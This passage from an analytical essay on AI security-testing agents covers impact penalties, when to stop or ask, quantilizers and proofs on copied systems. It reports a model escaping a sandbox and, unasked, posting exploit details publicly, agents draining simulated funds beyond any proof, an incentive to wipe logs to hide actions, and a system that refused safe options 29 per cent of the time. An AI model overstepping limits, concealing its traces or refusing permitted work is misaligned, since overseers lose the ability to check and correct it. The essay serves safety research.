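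Neither of the two ways to count that jump is satisfactory. Comparing the new estimate with the old one gives a penalty of 81, but only after the agent has acted, too late to influence its choice. If the agent instead recalculates both values using what it has learned, sending the request was worth 72.9 and waiting was worth 65.6. The penalty falls to 7.3 because the agent now knows that the route would also have been available if it had waited.

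An agent that only suspects the route works expects a penalty in between. If it gives the route a 10 per cent chance of working, it expects about 0.7 for the first step. So the penalty for the same request can be 0, 0.7, 7.3 or 81, depending on what the agent knew and when it did the calculation.

Naiff and Goel point out that any agent must calculate impact from its own imperfect model of the world, which gives it an incentive to alter that model until its actions look harmless. Merely failing to investigate where a request might lead would be enough to spoil a security test, because an agent that doesn't investigate will predict less impact than one that does, and so will seem gentler.

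### The argument for proving nothing

Access matters for what the agent might do. A report matters for what other people will do, and that effect can be far larger. Suppose the clinic's managers read the proof and close the website for a week. An agent with a penalty on all impact could then reason as follows:

1. The demonstration succeeds only if the managers come to believe something they did not believe before.
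2. Once they believe that strangers can read patients' records, they will close the website.
3. If the agent did nothing, the website would stay open.
4. The agent can predict the closure, so it can't treat the closure as chance.
5. Impact includes every predictable difference from the baseline, including what other people do in response.
6. The penalty for closing a clinic's website for a week is larger than any reward for a completed test.

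The agent should therefore prove nothing. This conclusion is strongest where a demonstration matters most, because managers react more strongly to worse dangers.

Armstrong and Levinstein saw a general form of this problem. Once people know that an AI system has done anything at all, they may report and comment on it, and the news might affect economic policy or AI development. There may then be no setting of the penalty that allows a useful action without also allowing a dangerous one.

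One could reject the sixth premise and raise the reward for proof, but a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for a website closure that the clinic's managers choose would also outweigh the penalty for one that the agent causes by crashing the server. The argument for a higher reward is that the closure might be unavoidable, like the broken eggs in an example from Krakovna and colleagues. They compare a robot that breaks a vase on a shortcut with one that breaks eggs for an omelette. The penalty should outweigh the small gain from the shortcut but not the large reward for the omelette, which nobody can make with whole eggs.

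The formula for minimal sufficient action avoids the conclusion differently, because it requires proof and only then compares impacts. It still has a bad effect if impact includes the managers' response, because the agent would then prefer the report that meets the standard but leads to the least action, perhaps one sent to a manager with no authority to close the site. If there is also a limit on how much impact the proof can justify, closing the site could exceed it, and the agent would again prove nothing.

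The fifth premise is the one to give up, at least in part, because it does not distinguish closing a website from telling its owner a good reason to close it.

### Exempting the report

Armstrong and Levinstein exempt a chosen message by changing the comparison. They imagine a backup system that sends a random message if the AI system never comes on. The designer compares the world in which the AI system sent a particular message with a world in which the backup happened to send the same one. The clinic's managers read the same report and close the website in both worlds, so the closure doesn't count as impact. If the agent also copied the database, the copy exists only in the first world, so it still counts.

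But this would exempt everything in the report. The agent could include a patient's name, or working attack code that anyone with the report could use, even though a proof that reveals no method would have been enough. It would also have no reason to avoid exaggerating. If the designer defined "report" loosely, even Krol's decision to go public might be exempt. An exemption would need to specify who receives the report and what it may contain.

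True statements can do harm too. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, studied changes to what people know or believe that an agent's stated objective doesn't include. In one of their simulations, a robot leaves a cupboard open, and a person looks in and correctly believes there is food inside. The person can't tell that the food has expired, eats it and falls ill. When the researchers also rewarded the robot for how well the person would do afterwards, given what the person had seen, the robot took the extra step of closing the cupboard. The researchers had written the person's possible behaviour by hand, which nobody can do for a clinic's managers.

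The objective is to make the managers believe the flaw exists, so by that definition their new belief is not a side effect. A patient's panic after hearing about the flaw is a side effect, and so is an attacker's knowledge of how to use it. This distinction is sensible, and exempting all of the report's effects ignores it.

### Counting only effects outside the report

Another option is to trace how each effect came about. If the agent's request overloads the server, the agent causes that directly. If the managers turn the server off because the proof convinced them, the effect passes through their beliefs. Suppose a slow server counts for 2 and the week's closure for 500. The total impact is 502, but only 2 of that didn't pass through the managers' beliefs.

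*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) developed the mathematics for separating routes like these. It addresses agents that earn more reward by manipulating people, such as recommendation systems that make their users' tastes more predictable. The method calculates the agent's reward as if the users' preferences were what they would have been under a default action. The agent may still change those preferences, but doing so earns it no extra reward.

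A designer can't apply this unaltered to a demonstration. If the agent's reward were calculated as though the managers' beliefs had never changed, the agent would have no reason to prove anything. The designer has to apply that assumption to the penalty instead, so that the agent is rewarded for convincing the managers and isn't penalised for what they reasonably do next.

Two difficulties remain. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't determine how much of an effect travelled by each route, so the designer needs a trustworthy causal model. Their method also assumes that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare whatever is being influenced to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives any amount of fumbling. That assumption can fail with people, since a manager may panic at a clumsily worded report even if the agent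 didn't intend it.

Naiff and Goel note that an agent limited in what it can do itself may persuade a person to do it instead. If the penalty excludes effects that pass through people's beliefs, the agent could obtain a whole database without penalty by asking an administrator for it and explaining that the test requires it.

### An audience that already knows

The remaining reply is to change the baseline. The designer could compare the demonstration with a world in which the clinic's own staff have already found the flaw, rather than one in which nobody learns of it. The clinic's managers would then close the website anyway, so the only effects that count against the agent are those added by its way of proving the flaw, such as the slow server or an opened file.

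Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a similar case, in which an AI system gives stock market advice and its impact is measured only against worlds where random advice also turned out well. The comparison is useful only if such luck isn't too unlikely. At the clinic, another tester could easily have found the same flaw. But the comparison is much less informative if the agent demonstrates a danger that nobody else could have discovered.

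This baseline treats false alarms correctly. If there is no flaw, managers who knew the truth would keep the website open, so a mistaken report that closes it for a week counts in full. If the agent exaggerates a small flaw, the extra disruption counts too. However, the agent has to use its own estimate of the truth, so if it is wrongly certain that there is a flaw, it will expect its false alarm to have no impact.

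Impact can be measured as if the audience already knew what the agent is trying to prove, odd as that may seem, because evidence and impact are separate quantities in the formula and can have separate baselines. *E* is measured from what the managers believe now, and *d* from what they would do if they were well informed. This is the most convincing of the replies, provided that somebody other than the agent checks whether the claim is true.

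### Cleaning up and covering up

After a test, the agent should remove what it added, except for records of its actions. Suppose it registered an account on the clinic's website and its requests left 40 entries in the server's logs. It should delete the account, since an intruder might find it, but deleting the log entries would be concealment, because the clinic needs them to check what the agent did.

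An impact measure may treat removing the account and wiping the logs as a return to normal, because neither the account nor the log entries would exist if the agent had never acted. If the measure deducts one point for each difference from that world, the agent recovers 1 point by removing the account and 40 by wiping the 40 log entries. The stepwise baseline would remove both incentives.

Comparing only the final state with the baseline also hides changes that were later reversed. By 20 June 2024, Kraken had its money back apart from some fees, so a measurement on that day would have missed most of the $3 million that CertiK had withdrawn.

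Lindner and colleagues describe this kind of undoing as an agent that "covers up its tracks". They propose that an agent may undo what it did along the way but not the results of its task. This rule works for the shopper who closes the front door, but not for the logs. The log entries and the account both result from requests the agent made along the way, not from convincing the managers, so the rule, taken literally, would let the agent delete both.

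Another definition in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper comes even closer to rewarding concealment. They suggest that an AI system has low impact if someone in the future would struggle to tell whether it had ever been switched on, and they compare it to a resident of nineteenth-century London who left no record. In one version, an ideal observer receives a growing random sample of facts about the future, and the more facts the observer needs to work this out, the lower the system's impact. A demonstration has to leave evidence, so it does badly on this test unless the report is exempt, and even then wiping the logs would improve the score.

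The two kinds of tidying differ in how they affect what people can know. Klassen and colleagues list covert changes to the world among the ways an AI system can create false beliefs. If the agent removes the account and mentions it in the report, the clinic's staff know what happened, but if it wipes the logs, they may conclude that nobody touched the database.

Another kitchen simulation shows why people's expectations matter. A robot takes utensils and dishes from two cupboards to cook a meal. If it follows only its ordinary reward, it puts everything into the corner cupboard because that is quickest. A person who expects the dishes in the other cupboard then loses 7 points searching for them, or never finds them if they check only one place. A robot that considers what the person has seen puts each item back where it came from and loses 4 points by doing so.

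Even this method might let the agent wipe the logs. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that it has no direct penalty for causing false beliefs. It penalises a false belief only if the belief leads the person to do worse, and the clinic's staff might never look at the logs.

A designer could add an auxiliary goal that belongs to the clinic instead of the agent, which is to find out what the tester did. Removing the account and reporting it would leave the clinic just as able to do this, while wiping the logs would make it much harder. The goal also implies that if the logs have captured part of a patient's record, the agent should tell the clinic which entries contain private data and let the clinic decide whether to delete them.

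### What a measure for demonstrations must distinguish

Choosing between demonstrations requires measuring at least four things. Access held is what the agent could still do after the owner repairs the flaw. Access used is what it read, copied or changed. Information released is what anyone learned, including people the agent did not need to convince. Traces left are what the agent added and did not remove, and the records it removed but should have kept.

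| Course of action | Access held after the repair | Access used | Information released | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the planted record, remove the account and report both | None | One made-up record | Managers learn of the flaw | Full logs |
| The same, but keep the account | A working account | One made-up record | Managers learn of the flaw | Full logs, open account |
| The same as the first, but wipe the logs | None | One made-up record | Managers learn of the flaw, but can't check the test | Missing logs |
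| Read one real record instead | None | One real record | The agent also sees a patient's details | Full logs |
| Copy the database instead | A copy of every record | Every record | The agent also holds every patient's details | Full logs, a copy |

The first course of action is at least as good as the others in every column, so the clinic can prefer it without deciding how many log entries equal one patient's privacy. Giving *d* a single value would require that decision.

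If the clinic hasn't planted a test record, the agent might have to choose between opening one real patient's file and keeping its account for a week until a manager can watch a live test. Opening the file is worse for the patient, but keeping the account leaves a way in for longer. The clinic should decide before the agent starts which of these matters more.

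## When the agent should stop, give up or ask

Suppose the clinic's agent has read the planted record and told the managers. It could stop there, or it could read the record again, repeat the test from another network and recheck its report for errors. None of these steps opens a real patient's file, but an agent with no reason to stop will eventually run out of harmless checks.

### How a limited goal produces unlimited effort

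An agent with a small goal can keep working on it long after it appears to have met it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, and to correct any mistakes. It can then keep running more batches of tests. Each batch is worth much less than the one before, but the agent carries on as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

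A demonstration can also continue indefinitely. Suppose the agent maximises the probability that it has proved its claim to the managers. That probability never reaches 1, because the agent may have misread a reply or the managers may have misunderstood the report. Another check could always catch a mistake in time to fix it, so if the agent's objective doesn't penalise further checks, it will always prefer checking to stopping.

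The argument for checking depends on the agent being able to repair a faulty proof. A check may raise or lower the agent's confidence, but an agent that follows Bayes' rule expects no change on average. Bostrom notes that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect a decision.

Suppose a proof is worth 1,000 points and has a 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake that would make it worthless, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance. The first check is worth 9 points, the second 0.9 and the third 0.09. If checks lose the agent no points, it never stops. If each check deducts half a point, the agent stops after two, and even at a millionth of a point it stops after seven. The claim that an agent will check forever therefore depends on the premise that nothing counts against continuing, and that is the premise to challenge. But the agent counts only what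 its objective includes. If the objective deducts points for server time but not for invading patients' privacy, opening a thousand files to be surer still loses the agent few points.

Bostrom returned to the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that IEET, a technology-ethics institute, quotes in a summary. The agent has to make a million paperclips but can never be certain it has succeeded, so it keeps making them. It might also build an enormous computer to help it think about how it could have gone wrong.

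A deadline helps with part of this. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, suggests short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. If the agent's goal is for the managers to be convinced by noon on Friday, nothing it does afterwards can affect whether it succeeds. "As soon as possible" is a worse instruction, because the agent could finish quickly and then keep checking forever whether it had succeeded. The Friday deadline still doesn't limit how hard the agent works before noon.

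### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a case in which a model kept going after it had demonstrated a capability. The company had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in a sandbox, a computer closed off from most of the internet. The model was instructed to escape and send a message to the researcher running the evaluation, and it did both. Without being asked, it then posted details of its escape to several websites, on pages that were hard to find but technically public. Anthropic described the posting as an effort to demonstrate success.

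The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) counts only the posting as an incident and excludes the escape and the message, which Anthropic had requested. I think this distinction is right, because the message was already enough proof by any reasonable standard. A researcher who gets an email from a machine that shouldn't be able to send one has very few explanations other than an escape. The posts added nothing the researcher needed and gave strangers information about the exploit. Anthropic said the model did not reach the company's internal systems or the model's own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

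Bostrom's argument would explain the posting if the model was trying to make its success as certain or as visible as possible and had no reason not to publish. Training that rewarded models for showing off their results could also have led to the posting without any such calculation, and a single case can't show which explanation is right. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, treat the case as a warning about what capable models do when given a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. They also report that Anthropic considered the final version greatly improved, though not entirely free of reckless behaviour.

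### Accepting what is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often set an aspiration level and accept an option that reaches it, instead of maximising. He called this satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that reaching the acceptable range changes how the agent behaves, so satisficing is more than a way to approximate maximising with less computation.

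A designer can easily put the level in the wrong place. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) expresses Simon's idea as a function *u* that is 1 if the outcome *x* exceeds a reference point *x*<sub>0</sub>, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that maximises the expected value of this function hasn't stopped maximising, since

$$\mathbb{E}[u(x)] = P(x > x_0).$$

The agent is now maximising the probability that the outcome is good enough, as the paperclip agent was. To stop, it also needs a threshold for that probability, such as the standard *s* in the formula for minimal sufficient action.

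According to IEET, Bostrom considered a threshold of 95 per cent probability but wasn't satisfied with it, because nothing guarantees that the agent would reach it in a way that people would find normal. In the clinic example, reading the planted record, opening a real one, copying the database and altering it all meet a standard of 0.90, so a satisficing agent may do any of them. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers them. If it starts with the least intrusive, it stops at the planted record, but if it starts with the attack it knows best, it may copy the whole database.

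Satisficing also fails if the level is out of reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* reports that exploration does not settle when the level is too high. If a manager demands 99.9 per cent certainty from an agent that can reach only 95 per cent, the agent will therefore keep testing forever unless it has some other reason to give up.

### Least impact and fixed budgets

Requiring the least impact as well as a sufficient proof rules out copying the database. It also gives the agent a reason to stop, because another check adds impact to a proof that is already good enough. But finding the minimum is an optimisation, and the agent could spend weeks looking for something slightly gentler than reading the planted record. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, advise against choosing an action solely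 by minimising any safety measure, because the unintended consequences of optimisation are among the things they want to avoid. They would choose at random, with safer actions more likely. For the clinic, it is simpler to limit the search by having the agent work down a short written list.

An agent can also start checking again because it doubts that its proof meets the standard. It is safer to end the job at an event, such as the security manager's reply accepting the report, than when the agent is confident enough that the manager is convinced. The agent could doubt the reply too, so the rule should end the job when that reply arrives, without requiring the agent to work out what the manager really thinks.

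A fixed budget ends every run, but it limits the number of actions, not the harm they cause. Forty requests may be far more than the proof needs, and a single request can copy a database. Almost any budget large enough for Mythos Preview to escape its sandbox would also have let it post a few web pages.

A designer also can't rely on the agent to stop at a sensible point within the budget. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a language model tried to make programs run faster and could report that it had nothing promising left to try. It often did so too early, either after one large improvement or after repeated failures, and the experimenters' software sometimes had to prompt it to continue.

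Stopping when a score stops rising is not much better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that true quality may fall while the measured score is still rising. If the clinic's agent rewrote its report until an AI judge stopped giving it higher marks, the report might become more alarming and less accurate. The paper recommends using protected evidence of quality to decide when to stop, which here could be the opinion of a reviewer whose feedback isn't used in the rewriting.

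### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from a 2016 paper, limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. It needs a base distribution, such as a record of how often human testers take each action. The agent ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best tenth of the distribution and picks an action from it at random, weighted by how often testers take it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, calls this a formal version of satisficing.

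Write *D(a)* for the chance that an ordinary tester takes action *a*, and *Q(a)* for the chance that the quantilizer does. If the agent keeps the best fraction *q*, then *Q(a)* is never more than *D(a)/q*. Multiplying by the damage *c(a)* and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

If ordinary testers cause €20 of expected damage and the agent samples from the best tenth of their actions, its expected damage is at most €200. Here is an invented record that produces those numbers. Actions are ranked by the evidence they provide, with copying just above reading a real record.

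| Action | Ordinary testers | Damage | Agent using the best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note the version | 30% | €0 | 0% |
| Harmless test request | 40% | €0 | 0% |
| Read the planted record | 24.8% | €0 | 48% |
| Read one real record | 5% | €200 | 50% |
| Copy the database | 0.2% | €5,000 | 2% |
| Expected damage | €20 | | €200 |

An agent that took the top-ranked action would copy the database and cause €5,000 of damage every time. The quantilizer does so in one test out of 50. It also never does anything that testers never do, however well the action scores. MIRI points out that this could answer an old objection to satisficing, that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser because a maximiser will usually do well enough. If building one is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer is unlikely to do it.

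But the agent in the table still opens a real patient's file half the time, because it ranks stronger evidence higher even when weaker evidence would satisfy the managers. It does less damage on average if it samples from all the actions that meet their standard of 0.90. Those actions make up 30 per cent of what testers do, so expected damage falls to €20 divided by 0.3, or about €67.

### Where the quantilizer's bound stops helping

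The bound applies to an average, so an expected €200 per test could still mean one disaster costing €200,000 in every thousand tests. And if the base distribution is a poor guide to what is safe, ten times its expected damage may be very large.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent acts repeatedly. Suppose copying the database takes three steps, and the agent samples each step separately from the best tenth. Each choice can multiply the chance of the harmful step by 10, so the whole sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. A sequence that testers follow once in 100,000 tests could then occur once in 100. Sampling complete plans instead reduces the factor to 10, but somebody has to supply a distribution of complete plans. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

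*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses a subtler problem, caused by hidden benefits. The bound assumes that the ranking leaves out only costs. Suppose the testers' €20 is really €500 of damage offset by €480 of unrecorded benefits, such as warning staff before a test. The best tenth could contain all the damage and none of the benefits, which would make the expected damage €5,000. Carey shows that a quantilizer still has a guarantee, though a weaker one, if such benefits have a known upper limit. If both the benefits and the costs can be unlimited, imitating the testers is the only strategy with a guarantee.

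Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer tasks in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, while the designer wanted it to travel. Agents that maximised the score learned to game it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. The quantilizers did clearly better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations only on the robot task, and only when they copied the top 1 per cent. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task where the guarantee applied.

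If there is no record of human testers, a language model could supply the base distribution. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this gains little, because a quantilizer that is more powerful than the underlying model is also more dangerous. Quantilizing also takes many attempts, about a thousand to pick from the best thousandth.

### Aiming for a range

Dima and colleagues give the agent a set of acceptable results instead of a quantity to maximise. The designer could require at least a 90 per cent chance of convincing the managers and at most a 1 per cent chance of opening a real record. At each step the agent chooses a candidate action fairly freely, then randomises between it and other actions so that the expected result stays within the set. It then updates its target for the next step, making sure the new target is still achievable. Because this leaves some choice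 of actions, the designer can favour those that are safer in other ways, such as actions that leave the agent less able to disrupt the system if it malfunctions.

Again, the guarantee only covers the average. If the clinic asked for expected evidence of exactly 0.90, an agent could read the planted record (0.95) six times in seven and stop at the test request (0.60) the seventh time. The average would be 0.90, but one client in seven would get evidence well below that. Specifying the chance of convincing the managers avoids this problem, though an agent with a 1 per cent allowance may still open real files in one test out of a hundred. The method also requires a model of everything that could happen and how likely it is, which a tester on an unfamiliar network doesn't have.

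### A test that can end in failure

With these methods, an agent can tell when it has done enough, but it also needs to know when to give up if it keeps failing. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s.

Suppose the exploit at the clinic depends on split-second timing, and the agent wants to know whether it works about half the time or only one time in ten. Each attempt asks for the planted record. The agent keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. A success multiplies it by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the clinic accepts a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, the agent stops when the ratio reaches

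$$\frac{1-0.05}{0.05} = 19 \quad\text{or falls to}\quad \frac{0.05}{1-0.05} \approx 0.0526.$$

| Results so far | Running ratio | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 5 | Continues |
| 2 successes | 25 | Stops and reports that the exploit works about half the time |
| 3 successes, 3 failures | 21.4 | Stops and reports the same |
| 5 failures | 0.0529 | Continues, just short of the limit |
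| 6 failures | 0.0294 | Gives up |
| 1 success, 8 failures | 0.0454 | Gives up |

The test ends in favour of the exploit working half the time if the first two attempts succeed, and in favour of it working one time in ten if the first six fail. On average, the agent needs six or seven attempts at the higher success rate and eight or nine at the lower one. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 13 to keep the risk of each error below 5 per cent.

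Giving up here means abandoning the claim that the exploit works half the time. An exploit that works one time in ten is still dangerous to a clinic whose attackers can try all night, so the agent should base the rates it tests on what the clinic would act on. It should fix them before it starts. If the true rate is near 27 per cent, the ratio doesn't tend to move either way and the test can drag on, so the clinic should also set a cap, perhaps 20 attempts, after which the agent reports that the test was undecided.

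The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the agent can tell a success from a failure. The second assumption fails in *ATOBench*, where software disguised every usual success as a failure. Following the calculation, the agent would have given up after six attempts and been wrong about the flaw, though it would have spared the shop many useless requests.

### Giving up has to be an option

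A stopping point doesn't help an agent that must always choose one of the actions it is offered. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, tested small models that pick from a list of proposed actions. In one set of 80 cases, every proposal was unacceptable, such as a choice between wiping a live database to free disk space and cracking the administrator's password. A model without a refusal option never refused, but after the researchers added one and trained the model to use it, it refused in 100 per cent of cases.

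Their own system goes further, drawing on the economist Reinhard Selten's account of how people lower their aspirations. When no option satisfies every goal, the system lowers one designated goal by a step and searches again. The other goals have floors, and if every option breaks a floor, the system refuses them all. It also refused all 80 bad sets. But when a safe option was available, it refused 29 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for the simpler model, so the floors made it overcautious.

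The clinic's agent could use the same procedure, treating its claim as the goal it may lower. If it can't show that strangers can read patients' records, it can show instead that the search box runs strangers' commands. It would not go below a set minimum of privacy for patients. It also shouldn't lower the managers' standard of proof, because it would then be presenting weak evidence as proof.

### When to ask

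An overseer often has options the agent lacks. The clinic's managers can plant a record, look at their own code or decide they have already seen enough. Asking them is therefore most useful when the agent would otherwise have to choose between going too far and proving too little.

Suppose there is no planted record, and the agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the managers would object to its opening one real file. Opening the file against their wishes means a loss of 50, giving up when they would have agreed means a loss of 20, and asking means a loss of 2. The expected loss is 0.3 × 50, or 15, from going ahead and 0.7 × 20, or 14, from giving up, so the agent should ask. With the same losses, asking is best whenever the chance of an objection is between 4 and 90 per cent. Below that range the agent can go ahead, and above it the agent should leave the file closed.

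Such a calculation is hard to trust when a mistake would be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so small risks add up quickly. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand steps.

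Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the agent can do almost as well as the mentor while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains how: the agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks in unfamiliar ones. An agent whose managers have approved one row count could run another, but it should ask before accessing a system it has never seen.

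*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more practical list of things to consider before interrupting a person: whether the agent can reverse the action, whom it affects, how sure the agent is of its instructions, what the action costs and how new it is. The guide counts reading files as reversible and says it generally needs no approval. That is reasonable for an agent tidying up its owner's documents but wrong for a security tester, because reading a patient's file can't be undone.

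### What asking costs

Asking causes delay, but an agent can reduce it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share one person's attention and are each missing a piece of information. When an agent has finished everything else, the best policy compares its number of failed searches with two thresholds to decide whether the agent should search again or ask. The agent can also keep searching while it waits for a reply and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. While waiting, a security tester should run only the checks it already has permission to run.

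The larger problem is that people stop reading the questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites consultation responses in which Anthropic and Perplexity both describe this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. If the clinic's manager approves 80 per cent of requests without looking, asking about the real file has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.8 × 50, or 12, plus the 2 for asking. The total of 14 is no better than giving up.

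An agent can become less safe if it asks a person about more of its actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that safety is highest when software refers only some of an agent's actions to a person, because every referral tires the reviewer who has to judge the next one. Microsoft has argued for referring only uncertain or higher-impact actions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) sorts actions into those to execute, ask about and refuse, so that no one has to review clearly forbidden actions.

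When the agent asks for a decision, it should give its own recommendation last. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The agent should first describe what it has shown so far, what remains in doubt and what it would see if it opened the file. The managers should be able to change the plan as well as approve it, since planting a record may be better than either approving or rejecting the original plan. If nobody answers by an agreed time, the agent should report what it has proved and leave the file closed.

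## Proof from copies, planted tokens and cryptography

The clinic's managers can plant a fake record for the agent to open, so they don't have to decide whether it may open a real one. Opening the fake record is less harmful and can still convince them that the agent can get in. The agent can also attack a copy of the system, where it can't expose any patient's file, or use cryptography to prove that it knows a working attack without revealing it.

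### Attacking a copy

Blockchains are unusually easy to copy. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and it can run smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money. Anyone can download the contracts and balances, so a tester can rebuild a lending service, including its deposits, on their own computer without asking permission. An outsider can't do this with the clinic, because copying its database would itself be the harm. The clinic would have to build the copy itself and fill it with false data, as NIST suggests.

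Neodyme's *How to Become a Millionaire, 0.000001 BTC at a Time* describes a flaw in lending contracts on the Solana blockchain. The security firm proved the flaw on a copy in December 2021. Customers of these contracts swap coins for collateral tokens and later swap them back. The contracts rounded each swap to the nearest multiple of the coin's smallest unit, so with the right amount, both swaps rounded up and the customer gained one unit. Neodyme had reported the flaw publicly in June, but the repair stalled, probably because one unit of most coins was worth far less than the transaction fee. But Bitcoin's smallest unit on Solana was a millionth of a coin, worth about five cents, or 50 times the fee.

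Neodyme copied the program of the lending service Solend to its own machine. It also copied Solend's bitcoin reserve, the price feeds the program used, and the network's clock, which the program needed to calculate interest. It gave an invented attacker 10 bitcoin, searched for an amount that would round up twice, and then deposited and withdrew 0.328 bitcoin, which left the attacker with 10.000001.

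Those five imaginary cents were enough because Neodyme could calculate the potential loss from them. One transaction could fit 150 to 200 repeats, for a gain of about $7.50, and Neodyme expected to get 300 transactions through each second. It gave the total as $27 million an hour, though its own figures multiply to about $8 million. Solend confirmed the flaw within two and a half hours and repaired it the same day. CertiK had made a similar case with a live exchange's money.

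CertiK couldn't have answered its question about alarms by testing on a copy, though. Neodyme doubted that anyone would have noticed a slow attack, but this was a guess, because its copy had no staff or monitoring. Writing the exploit also took most of a day, during which the real flaw stayed open.

### AI agents on copied blockchains

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a project with Anthropic that used copies of blockchains to measure how much AI agents could steal. Their test, SCONE-bench, has 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the software copies the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. It gives the agent the source code, a million of the chain's own coins and 60 minutes to write an exploit. The agent succeeds if its script leaves it at least 0.1 coins richer.

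Xiao and colleagues set this threshold for proof in advance, high enough that agents couldn't pass with trivial trading gains. But it requires more exploitation than is needed to prove the flaw. On Ethereum, 0.1 coins are worth hundreds of dollars, so an exploit like Neodyme's would have to run thousands of times to pass.

Some agents went far beyond the threshold. On one contract GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by draining every pool with the same weakness. This is a harmless way to measure severity on a copy, but it would be theft on a live chain.

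Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. The models might have learned about some of these attacks in training, so Xiao and colleagues also looked at contracts that attackers first exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, or about 56 per cent, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the money, so the total is a poor measure of how many flaws the agents could find.

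Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then examined copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in the simulation, and running GPT-5 on every contract cost $3,476. One flaw let anyone collect fees by naming themselves as the beneficiary. The researchers found no way to contact the developer, and four days later a real attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000. The proof on the copy also held for the real contract, but nobody who could repair the contract had seen the proof.

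These models are no longer the strongest. In 2026 Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on an updated SCONE-bench, where it outperformed every other model evaluated.

### What has to match

A proof on a copy carries over to the live system only if the two match in everything the exploit depends on:

- The program. Neodyme suspected six lending services of running the flawed code, but only three were vulnerable. Two turned out to use different code, and one had already applied part of the repair.
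- The data. The rounding trick needed a particular amount at a particular exchange rate, which changes as loans earn interest.
- Settings and permissions. The clinic's search box might be able to read every table on the copy but only the opening hours on the live site.
- Outside inputs, such as the clock and price feeds that Neodyme had to copy.
- The attacker's resources. A million Ether would have been worth billions of dollars in late 2025, and few thieves start with that.
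- Defences and other users, which copies usually lack.

Suppose the exploit works on the clinic's copy, and the managers think there is a chance *m* that the copy matches the live site. If it matches, they are 99 per cent sure that the live site has the flaw. If it doesn't, they fall back on their original 10 per cent. Their overall confidence is then

$$0.99\,m + 0.10\,(1-m).$$

With *m* at 0.8 this comes to 81 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the managers need *m* to be about 0.9. Running the exploit another hundred times on the copy won't raise *m*, because it doesn't show whether the copy matches the live site. The clinic's staff can reduce that doubt by comparing the two systems' settings, and the agent can help with a mild test on the live site. If the agent has already taken every false record from the copy, and then gets the live search box to add two numbers and count the rows in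 the patient table, the managers have little reason left to doubt that the same theft would work on real records.

The agent also has to know which system it is attacking, and in 2026 some agents took real systems for simulations.

### Planted tokens

A token is a planted secret, like the clinic's made-up patient or the flag in capture the flag. Its main advantage is that the owner and the agent agree on the standard of proof before the test. If the managers have agreed that producing the token proves access, they have no good reason to ask for a second record later, and the agent knows when to stop. Even a sceptical reviewer can check the proof in seconds by comparing two strings.

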